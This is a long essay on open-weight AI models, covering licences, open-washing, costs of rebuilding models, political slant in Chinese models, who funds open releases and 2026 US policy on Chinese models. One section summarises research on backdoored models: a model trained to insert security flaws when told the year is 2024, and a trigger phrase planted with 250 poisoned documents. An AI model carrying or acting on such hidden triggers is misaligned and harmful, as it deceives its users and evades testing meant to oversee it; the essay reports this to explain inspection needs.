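Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* is stricter for Europeans. It withholds the rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people living in the European Union and companies based there. Both Llama 4 models Meta released are multimodal. A person in Germany may use a product that someone else has built on Llama 4, but may not run the model at home. Europeans who obey the licence therefore depend on another company, a dependence that open weights are supposed to prevent.

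Moonshot AI is more generous to citizens. Anyone may use, change, sell and pass on K3, and the licence never requires them to delete it. The main restriction is that a business selling access to the model itself needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Very large products built on K3 must also display its name. Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt from both rules, and a cooperative of 1,000 people sharing one copy would be far below the thresholds.

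But most people will use K3 through a host, and Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* notes that almost every cloud company reselling models exceeds $20 million. Moonshot therefore has some say over who can compete with it. On the day the weights came out, Willison (2026) found seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at about Moonshot's price. The similar prices could reflect their agreements with Moonshot or similar costs. Hosts can also add their own rules. Databricks forbids its customers to use Kimi models or their output to build a competing model, a restriction absent from K3's licence.

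### Open-washing

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes open-washing as marketing a system as "open" to influence regulators and customers while withholding what they would need to examine or reuse it. The label gives companies a good reputation, and in Europe it may also exempt them from some of the AI Act's paperwork.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse made the most careful attempt to measure the practice in *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024). They examined 40 text generators and six image generators whose developers called them open, with OpenAI's closed models for comparison. They gave each system 1 for open, 0.5 for partly open or 0 for closed on each of 14 points, such as whether the developer had published the weights, training data, code and a scientific paper, then added up the scores. Every judgement links to public evidence, so others can dispute it.

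OLMo, BloomZ and AmberChat, all from research groups outside the big companies, ranked highest for openness. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered weights and little else, and the models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere were all in the lower ranks. Almost half of the text generators would count as open if judged only on weights, but only a handful would if judged on openness about how developers taught the models to follow instructions.

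The survey is good evidence that the label often misleads, but a high score doesn't mean that a model protects its users. All 14 points count equally, so a peer-reviewed paper adds as much to the score as the training data. The survey grew into the European Open Source AI Index, which in August 2026 ranked Apertus second and OLMo fourth of about 120 model families. Kimi K2.5 and Llama 4 ranked below eightieth and the GLM family lower still, yet a GLM model helped Hugging Face when hosted models refused.

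In April 2026 the European Open Source AI Index criticised the French company Mistral for releasing weights without data, and praised Apertus for releasing both. It argued that Europe needs large open datasets and "does not need more open-weight models." That may be right for researchers and for companies that want to train their own models, but another open-weight model would probably help a European business that had just lost access to a hosted one.

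Open-washing sometimes comes from people other than the developer. Jasser complains that people call K3 open source, but Willison notes that Moonshot consistently calls it "open weight". Similarly, Meta released a small model under the Apache licence in August, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) described it as "open source". But in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, Saini (2026) reports that Amanda Brock, who runs the British open-technology group OpenUK, said the licence was truly open source, unlike Llama's, but the model was not, because Meta had released only the weights.

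### The dispute over what "open source AI" requires

The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. To meet it, according to BigDATAwire (2024), a developer must publish the weights and all the code used to prepare the data and to train, test and run the model. The developer need not publish the data, but must describe it in enough detail for "a skilled person" to build "a substantially equivalent system".

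Many open-source programmers objected that this left out the most important part. Others thought nobody should apply the term to AI. A year later, FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) found that Brock and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original software definition, were still unconvinced.

The definition's supporters had practical reasons for the compromise. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* argues that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, while closed developers could train on anything. The group's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written while the definition was still a draft, adds that developers who disclose their datasets invite complaints about them. Closed companies may have used the same questionable material, but proving it is much harder. In the official announcement, quoted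 in The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024), Mozilla's Ayah Bdeir said that the rule still demands more than many supposedly open models provide.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse object to any yes-or-no definition of open source AI. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a forum discussion started by juliaferraioli, they warned that a single definition gives corporate lobbyists a single target. They argued that it is safer to report how open each part of a model is.

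A good description of the training data could let a well-funded institute train a similar model on similar text. But someone looking for slant needs the data itself, because a developer who had removed articles about a massacre would be unlikely to mention it in the description.

### Why full openness may leave power where it is

Widder, Whittaker and West argue in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that publishing everything about a model would still not disperse power very far. They accept that the most open models let outsiders examine, reuse and extend them. But few organisations can pay for the chips, data and labour needed to train a large model from scratch, and serving one to millions of people is also expensive. Even the nonprofit groups behind the most open models usually rent their computers from large technology companies. Those companies can also gain from open projects by setting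 the standards that everyone builds on and using the unpaid work of outside developers. Widder and colleagues conclude that openness is necessary but not sufficient for a more equal AI industry, and that it could strengthen the big companies if there are no other checks on them.

The history of Android supports them, and so does the cost of running K3. Apertus is a partial exception because its developers trained it on a public supercomputer, but few countries have one large enough. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) proposes that communities own compute and data together and make their own rules for sharing them, much as farmers have long managed shared irrigation systems. He counts the shortage of compute among the main obstacles. Compute is harder to share than weights, which people can copy without depriving anyone else, because two people cannot use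 the same chip at full speed at once.

Widder and colleagues are mostly concerned with who can build AI and compete in the market. Their argument applies less to people who only want to keep a tool they already have. A local copy of a good model, for example, would have helped the customers who lost Claude Fable 5 in June, even though Amazon and Microsoft still owned most of the data centres.

### A ladder of independence

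Independence can be divided into four ascending levels: being able to run, adapt, inspect and rebuild a model. These resemble the four freedoms of free software, but with models, permission is often easier to get than the means to use it.

| What a user can do | What it takes | What it guards against | Which releases allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Weights and enough hardware | A developer or government that cuts off access | All four, though Llama 4's licence excludes Europeans |
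| Adapt | Weights, more hardware and some skill | Refusals that somebody else imposed | All four, with the same exception |
| Inspect | Weights to test behaviour, and data to trace its causes | Hidden slant or sabotage | OLMo 3 and Apertus fully, the others in part |
| Rebuild | Code, data or a full description of it, and millions of dollars | A supplier who stops | OLMo 3 and Apertus |

Adapting a model usually means fine-tuning it, which takes more memory than running it because the computer has to keep track of the adjustments as well as the weights. A common shortcut is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones. Hobbyists can fine-tune small models this way, but K3's original weights alone still take up 1.56 terabytes of fast memory.

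Rebuilding Apertus would cost an estimated $19 million in chip time, at September's price of $4.29 an hour for an H200. The Swiss team trained 70 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens. At six calculations per weight for each token, that took 6.3 × 10^24 calculations, or about 4.4 million chip-hours if a chip performs 4 × 10^14 calculations a second in practice. The same method gives $3.4 million for OLMo 3, which has 32 billion weights and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. These figures leave out salaries and failed attempts, but a national government or a group of universities could afford either model.

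For that money they would get a model of 2025 quality. If Moonshot stopped releasing models, it might make more sense to train K3's weights further on new data than to rebuild. K3's licence allows further training, which doesn't require the original data. But the new model could inherit whatever Moonshot had put into the weights.

### Political slant in Chinese models

Chinese law requires public AI services to follow the Communist Party's political line, so Chinese models are the obvious place to look for an inherited political slant. In September 2025 the US government's testers at CAISI reported on several DeepSeek models that they had downloaded and run on their own servers. The models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models used for comparison. The White House had asked CAISI to look for this, so the choice of test was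 not neutral. But the result does mean that running the weights on your own servers, without DeepSeek's filters, does not remove the slant.

In February 2025, Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model modified to remove Chinese government censorship. Perplexity's experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. The company then collected 40,000 questions on those topics in several languages, prepared factual answers and fine-tuned R1 on them. In Perplexity's tests, the new model answered nearly all of more than 1,000 sensitive questions directly, and its scores in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed.

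R1 1776 shows what adapting a model can do. DeepSeek could not stop Perplexity from changing its model, and anyone could download the result. But the test covered the same kinds of topic as the training, so it could not detect slant on subjects nobody had thought to list. The repair was also fragile. Can Rager and colleagues reported in 2025 that a smaller R1 1776 model answered freely at full precision, but that a compressed copy went back to refusals in line with the Chinese government's position. People with ordinary computers usually run compressed copies.

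Newer tests suggest the problem persists. In a study published in February 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more mistakes, though several of the models tested were already old. In July, Jasser asked K3 about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, and it refused to answer. He then asked for an educational app about major protests in history. K3 built one that covered the English revolt of 1381, Gandhi's Salt March, the Arab Spring and Black Lives Matter, but nothing from China.

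The omission worries Jasser more than the refusal, since a student who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. But this was one informal test of Moonshot's own app, so the refusal may have come from a filter that people who download K3 would not have. Jasser acknowledges this, and also that some Chinese models discuss such subjects honestly in English but follow the official position in Chinese.

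Fine-tuning can teach a model about an event that was never in its training data if somebody supplies the material, so his claim that it cannot restore missing history is too strong. But somebody first has to notice that the event is missing, which is much easier with a list of what the developer used. The Allen Institute offers a tool that searches OLMo's training data for phrases matching the model's answer, so a teacher can see where a claim may have come from. No outsider can do that with K3 or Llama 4. People in Brazil or India have as much reason to wonder what Meta left out of its training data as Americans have to wonder about Moonshot's.

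### Sabotage that testing may miss

Testers can find slant on famous subjects fairly easily because they know what to ask, but a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances is much harder to detect. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training, and a buyer who tested the model only with the earlier date would have missed it.

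Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer planted such a trigger. The closest known case is probably an accident. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's R1 to write software and found severe security flaws in 19% of its answers. When CrowdStrike said the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. Researchers could have looked for the cause if they had had access to the training data.

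Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that flaws and biases in a popular open model spread to everything built on it, and that a fix works only if the people downstream choose to install it. Staff at Z.ai, which itself publishes open weights, helped write the framework.

Published training data would not rule out hidden triggers either. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a trigger phrase in models of up to 13 billion weights by adding only 250 documents to the training data. The phrase just made the models produce gibberish, but an inspector would have had to find those documents among many millions. OLMo and Apertus make such a search possible, but they do not guarantee that it will succeed.

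### How much openness each adversary calls for

Being able to run and adapt a model is usually enough to protect its users against a company. A business that has K3 on its own machines can ignore Anthropic's prices and refusals without knowing what Moonshot trained K3 on. But it needs a licence that the developer cannot easily withdraw, so Llama 4 is a worse choice here than K3, even though both are only open-weight. If the developer stops releasing models, the business can switch to another developer's open model, as long as somebody still makes good ones.

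A country that wants protection against a foreign government needs a more open model. If its schools and ministries depend on a foreign model, slant and sabotage are serious risks, and it may one day lose access to the supplier. It should be able to inspect the model, and either rebuild it or train it further at home. Only fully open models currently allow all of this, and they are considerably less capable. A ministry could partly make up for that by using Apertus to write history lessons and K3 for tasks where slant matters less, such as tidying up spreadsheets.

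To protect themselves against their own government, citizens most need a working copy of a model that officials cannot switch off. The licence matters little, because a government can ban a model whatever its licence allows. Being able to rebuild the model is not much help either, because the state could easily find and stop a training run that takes millions of chip-hours. Being able to adapt the model becomes important if the government forces developers to make their models refuse certain requests.

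Whether citizens also need to inspect the model depends on who made it. K3's silence about Tiananmen Square poses little risk to someone in Ohio who uses the model to examine local police records. But a dissident in Shanghai would be relying on a model biased toward the government they are trying to resist. They would be safer with OLMo or Apertus, or with a model from a country whose government has no interest in Chinese politics, if there is one.

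## Meta's changes of course: who pays for open models

With OLMo or Apertus, people can rebuild a model of 2025 quality. People who want a newer one have to wait for somebody else to train it and give it away, and until 2025 most of them were waiting for Meta. Meta's record is a good test of the supply claim that somebody will keep releasing capable weights. In three years it opened its models, closed them and partly reopened them, and at the end Zuckerberg was still defending openness as strongly as ever.

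### From Llama to Muse

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of the first Llama models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta then made open release its policy. It released Llama 2 that July under a licence that allowed most commercial use. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 and said the largest version matched the best closed models. Zuckerberg published his essay in favour of open source the same day.

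By July 2025 Zuckerberg was more cautious, writing in an essay on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Llama 4 had disappointed many developers that spring, and Meta had set up a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, to start again. The group released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls this a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg said the Muse family would later include open models. A Meta spokesperson promised that the existing Llama models would remain available but, as WaveSpeedAI points out, did not mention new ones.

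Meta began its return to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a small model it had distilled from a larger Muse model. According to Axios, Meta also said it would publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the "coming weeks". On 2 September it released Muse Spark 1.3. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company would not say whether it would publish that model's weights too.

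Meta released the promised weights on 15 October, just over nine weeks after the announcement. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are used for each token. This is the model Meta had promised, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. Meta gave it extra safety training before release. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks this lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by only about one point. Two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the whole model, so a small office could run it without renting hardware.

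Meta kept its word, but it no longer releases its best models openly. A few days earlier it had unveiled a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Lambert places Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which were then two to three months old. Part of the lag between Meta's best model and the public's is therefore Meta's choice, and the company can lengthen it whenever it likes.

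The licence is also more restrictive than Muse Glimmer's. A company that takes in more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement to build products on Muse Spark Open. All users must accept Meta's use policy, and the terms also cover the model's output. People may still use the model freely inside their own organisations, and Lambert expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

### Why a company gives away something expensive

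Economists call two products complements when people use them together, like cars and petrol. If one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises, so a company that sells one has a reason to make the other cheap or free. Programmers call this strategy commoditising your complement.

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for iPhones, and said he did not want to depend on a rival's closed AI in the same way. He expected outside developers to improve Llama and the tools around it, and Meta to benefit from their work. He also said that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta did not sell access to models.

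Other companies have similar motives. tombedor.dev's *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad* points out that Nvidia sells chips whether people run open or closed models on them. It adds that if OpenAI's advertising business succeeded, Google and Meta could undercut that business by supporting free models without advertisements.

Lambert and the policy writer Dean Ball discussed a limit of this strategy in March 2026, in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*. Lambert was working on the OLMo models at the Allen Institute, and Ball had helped to write the White House's AI Action Plan. The Pentagon was then designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Ball thought the dispute would make many customers want AI that no government could take from them. He called open weights "the insurance policy" in a long fight between citizens and the state over AI. But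 neither man could say who would pay for it. Lambert said companies had never commoditised a complement "with something that costs a trillion dollars to make".

A high training cost is not by itself a reason to keep a model's weights private. If Meta needs Muse for its own apps, it has to pay for the training anyway, and publishing the weights adds almost nothing to the cost. The cost of publishing is mostly lost sales, which has grown since 2024, when Meta had no model sales to lose. By the summer of 2026 it was selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 for less than most rivals charged for comparable models. It could afford to do so because, as *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes, its advertising revenue can subsidise its models. Any host that offers an open version competes with that business. Rising training costs also leave fewer companies training such models, which makes it less likely that one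 of them will publish.

### The Chinese laboratories

Chinese companies now supply most of the best open-weight models. Leaving aside Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American start-up Reflection, Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open models that are better than the best Western one.

These companies mostly publish because they are trying to catch up. Lambert, who has visited several of them, thinks that most would like to be OpenAI or Anthropic, and that they released weights to win users, attention and feedback, especially in Silicon Valley. In a post of 17 July that onusoz (2026) copied in full, Ball wrote that the companies were partly motivated by ideology, but also that few people would pay for a second-best model from China. He added that China lacks the chips to serve many customers, the same shortage that made Moonshot turn away new K3 subscribers. Apart from ideology,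 these reasons would weaken if the companies succeeded, because a Chinese developer with the world's best model and enough chips to serve it would have good reason to charge for it.

Alibaba's Qwen team shows how quickly the outlook can change, and why forecasts based on a few months of releases, in either direction, deserve little confidence. In early March 2026 its technical leader, Junyang Lin, announced that he was leaving, and several colleagues left around the same time. Lambert had expected a year in which many open projects died because they were "too expensive and too similar". *Open weights are quietly closing up*, an essay from June, noted that Alibaba was offering more of its models first, or only, as hosted services. It also suggested that the Chinese state might merge its AI companies into one or two, as it had done with train manufacturers. Then in July Alibaba announced that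 it would publish the 2.4 trillion weights of Qwen 3.8, although it had usually offered its largest models only as hosted services.

Moonshot has changed its licence to earn money from other companies' use of its models. The Kimi K2 licence of July 2025, quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), required only that very large products display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, large hosts must make a deal with Moonshot. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3. The talks were at an early stage in August, but some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar agreements, according to *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

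Such terms may be the most promising way to pay for open models, though advocates of openness tend to regard them as a retreat. If hosts sold $1 billion of K3 services a year, a 30% share would bring Moonshot $300 million, and a university could still run the model on its own machines without paying Moonshot. People who use K3 through a host would probably pay somewhat more.

The Chinese government could still stop the releases. President Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI in a July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Lambert takes this as a sign that officials have looked for serious dangers in current models and found none, and he expects officials to act if they find any. Ball was surprised that they allowed the release of a model as good as K3, and thought they did so mainly because they don't take very advanced AI seriously enough. If either explanation is right,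 a more dangerous model could change the policy.

### Western companies, governments and donors

The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, about a trillion of them, in late October. It sells its services largely to organisations that want a supplier outside the United States and China. Lambert doubts a similar plan at Reflection to publish an excellent model and then charge companies for installing it on their own machines. A developer could also install a closed model there if its weights were suitably protected, so publishing them brings in little extra money.

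Amazon has mixed motives. It rents out computers, so a cheap model that runs on them is a complement to its business. Meta lists Amazon's cloud service as one place to download Muse Spark Open. But Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, which gives it a reason not to publish a model good enough to replace Claude.

Public and charitable projects do not have this conflict of interest, but they have much less money. Lambert said the Allen Institute had budgets of around $100 million, enough to train decent models, and that his own work there was "totally falling behind the frontier". To raise that much again, he would mostly have to win the support of a billionaire.

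The other possibility he saw was a consortium of companies that cannot afford a frontier model but know they need one to exist. Ball suggested adding sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds. A hundred companies paying $10 million each would raise $1 billion, less than Konwinski's estimate for one frontier model, and they would soon have to pay for the next. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates already fund open models, and Lambert expected more countries to join them without affecting the frontier.

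### Could citizens train their own?

Howard hoped in 2023 that volunteers would train large models on their gaming computers. The main obstacle is communication between the computers. In ordinary training, thousands of chips share their adjustments to the weights after every step, over connections thousands of times faster than a home internet line. Newer methods make training over the internet practical by letting each site train alone for many steps before sending the others a compressed summary of its changes.

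In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 chips across three continents. The largest well-documented run by March 2026 was Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights. It did about as well on standard tests as the similar-sized Llama 2 model of 2023. The table compares these runs with models trained in a single place. Its estimates are based on the same rough method as the earlier ones for Apertus and OLMo 3, at September's chip prices.

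| Model | Where the chips were | Weights | Training tokens | Calculations | Cost of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Scattered | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | $0.2 million |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Scattered | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | $1.4 million |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | One place | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | $3.4 million |
| Apertus (2025) | One place | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | $19 million |
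| Llama 3.1 (2024) | One place | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | $113 million |

Covenant-72B was trained with about an eightieth of the compute used for Llama 3.1, which was two years old by the summer of 2026. A typical participant in the training run contributed a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips and earned cryptocurrency for it, so the network consisted more of small firms and investors than of volunteers with gaming computers.

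The compute gap between decentralized and frontier training runs may narrow. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier runs, but that their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates held, decentralized runs would catch up in about five years. That is a long time in AI, and growth from such a small base usually slows.

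Money is less of a barrier than it looks. A million people giving $113 each could rent enough chips, all in one place, to train a model the size of Llama 3.1. With the methods of 2026, the result would be considerably better than Llama 3.1, but it would not be a frontier model, which would cost several billion dollars, or several thousand per person.

It is much cheaper to improve an existing model than to train a new one. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 over the internet by starting from one of Alibaba's open models and rewarding it for correct answers. Most of the work in this kind of training is having the model attempt problems, which separate machines can do with little communication. Citizens' groups could plausibly afford this and keep a good model useful for longer, but they would need a company like Alibaba to provide the starting model.

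### Ball's warning about the state

If neither companies nor citizens will pay indefinitely, governments might. In his July post, written after he joined OpenAI, Ball argued that a world dominated by open-weight models would probably end in "full AI communism". Strong open models limit what closed developers can charge. Their profits then fall, investors value them less, and they have less money for the next model. Open developers cannot replace that money, because they give their product away. If people still want better models, the state has to pay for them, and AI becomes a public service. The first and last steps of this argument are in Ball's post, and most of the steps between come from Lambert, who agrees that open models slow investment.

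Ball cites his time in the White House, when self-described accelerationists, who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible, lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups would train models there at a subsidy and then give them away. If he is right about where this leads, advocates who wanted AI beyond the government's control would depend on the government to pay for it, because no one else could afford to.

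Lambert disagrees with the remark about communism. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to remain among the world's most valuable companies despite the competition, and he welcomes somewhat slower investment because it gives society more time to deal with new AI abilities.

Ball's other critics mostly appeal to the history of software. Stout (2026) points out in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that private companies have long paid for open-source code, even though anyone can use it for free. Linux copied much of what Windows did, and companies then built Android and much of the cloud business on top of it. tombedor.dev explains that an app like Uber depends on many layers of software, and customers do not choose between apps based on the lower layers. Competitors therefore share the cost of those layers and compete on the rest. *Open-source communism* makes a similar point about programming languages,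 which Google and Microsoft fund and give away without alarming their investors.

These examples show that a free product need not come from the state. They are less convincing for frontier models, because a company can support Linux by paying a few programmers, while a new model costs billions of dollars up front. Stout also argues that if customers keep paying for the best models, free ones are no threat, and if they stop, they have decided that the best models are not worth the price. But Ball fears the second outcome, and Stout does not explain who would then train the next model.

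Prices suggest that customers still pay for closed models. K3 costs about $15 per million output tokens, according to 华尔街见闻. In September, two months after K3's launch, Anthropic was still charging $50 for the same number of tokens from Fable 5. List prices don't show how much either company sold, but Anthropic evidently did not think it had to match Moonshot's price. Ball's prediction assumes that open models dominate, whereas protecting citizens requires only that good ones exist. A market in which people pay extra for the newest model, and somebody openly publishes a slightly older one, could avoid the outcome he describes.

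Public funding would not necessarily defeat the purpose either. Switzerland paid for Apertus, but it cannot withdraw downloaded copies or see what people ask them. It can decide whether there is a next version and what goes into it, but this matters less if several governments fund rival models. Ball's warning applies much more strongly to a public service that keeps the weights on government machines. Relying on closed companies does not remove that danger, because a government could nationalise them. In March, before he joined OpenAI, Ball himself said that if the US government nationalised the leading laboratories, it could be one of the most tyrannical things ever to happen in the country.

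### What happens to old weights

If every developer stopped publishing open models, people would keep the ones they have and could still fine-tune them and connect them to newer information. Tasks whose requirements don't change would hardly be affected.

The downloaded models would quickly fall behind those that institutions could use. Llama 4 was a year old when Muse Spark came out, and its two versions scored 18 and 13 on the Artificial Analysis index against Muse Spark's 52, according to WaveSpeedAI. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, the best hosted models could handle tasks about ten times as long after one year, while the downloaded models would not improve. A tenants' association using a downloaded model against a landlord with the latest hosted one would be at a much greater disadvantage than today.

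Customers would lose bargaining power more gradually. *Open weights are quietly closing up* argues that an AI company that raised its prices fivefold overnight would now lose a huge number of customers to open models. It compares these models to generic medicines, which force drug companies to keep inventing better drugs. But generics become available because patents expire on a date set by law, and no law requires an AI company to publish its old weights.

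## The 2026 dispute over banning Chinese open models

A government can also act against weights that companies have already published. Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 prompted American officials to discuss how to discourage or stop the use of Chinese open models. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration were reviving plans that would amount to a ban. Most of the best open models were Chinese, so the dispute is a good test of whether a government can take open weights away from its own citizens.

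### What officials considered and what they adopted

The plans dated from 2025, when the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence. It also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. The NSA and the White House's cyber office considered a public warning. The White House also considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all of these plans, according to Axios, but some of those officials had left by the time K3 appeared.

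K3 also led the administration to accuse Moonshot of using distillation to copy Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation and objected only to large, covert operations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) said new listings seemed certain, but noted that Ball and Lambert doubted that distillation explained K3's performance. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that by mid-October the government had listed none of the accused companies over distillation.

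On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber-defence agency CISA officially warned that Chinese companies were distilling US AI models. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists the six companies they accused, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The agencies believed the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Their advisory did not forbid anyone to use the companies' models.

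The bans the government has adopted apply to its own departments. Congress restricted the Defense Department's use of DeepSeek in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (AGORA). The Department of Homeland Security then ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. The order is dated 24 July, but the department did not publish it until October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), it also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek, though agencies can ask for exceptions. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) notes that the department did not specify the security threats behind the decision.

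In November the administration discussed requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. Officials hoped to discourage such use without a new restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. One likely target was the rental company Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen.

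| Measure | Who would have to comply | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek ban in the 2026 defence act | Defense Department | In force |
| DeepSeek removal order | Civilian federal agencies | In force |
| Limits on remote access to advanced US chips | Overseas data centres and chip sellers | In force since 16 November |
| China FIREWALL Act, banning a wider range of Chinese models | Federal agencies, and so their software suppliers | Proposed in the House |
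| Section 1651 of the next defence bill, covering ten Chinese developers | Defense Department | Proposed in the Senate |
| Entity List or sanctions over distillation | Americans dealing with the listed company | Threatened |
| Duty to disclose use of Chinese models | American companies | Under discussion |

No measure in force by early December stopped an American company or citizen from running K3 privately.

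### The industry letter

On 24 July Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to share an open letter against restricting open weights. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, counted 35 signatory companies at the start. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined within days.

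Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is mostly about business. Its signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without paying frontier-model prices for every task. They also expect more competition among cloud companies and chipmakers, and less risk of customers being locked into one provider. On security, they say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that wider scrutiny makes AI safer. They concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They want the government to expand access to compute and avoid "premature restrictions".

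The letter therefore contains the part of the citizens' argument that concerns companies. Its warning about leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers" is a version of the withdrawal claim, and its promise that customers can run a model wherever they need to is the independence claim. But these customers are organisations. In the letter, individual Americans benefit mainly through lower prices and wider prosperity, and the signatories never suggest that citizens might need protection from their own government, which had taken Fable 5 offline six weeks earlier. They may have left this out because they were asking that government for a favour. The argument would also have been odd coming from Palantir, a signatory that sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces.

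The signatories had many commercial reasons to oppose a ban. Forlini (2026) notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that OpenAI may fear officials deciding which models it can release. Replit, a coding company, told Forlini that it welcomed the pressure Chinese models put on prices. The signatories also include DoorDash, a delivery company that uses Kimi for some internal tasks, and SpaceX, which bought a company whose coding model was built on Kimi. Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter never mentions China or Moonshot, although K3 had prompted the threat of a ban.

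Mozilla had less to gain from cheap models, and Krikorian's reasons for signing come closer to the citizens' argument. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) argues that a provider's power to revoke access comes from its customer contracts, so the provider cannot use it against people who were never customers. He also warns that power is moving from models to the software around them, which controls what a model can see, remember and do. Farmers who owned their tractors but not the tractors' software had the same problem. Someone with a free copy of K3 could still depend on a company that holds years of their conversations and will not let them take the records elsewhere.

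### Anthropic's three proposals

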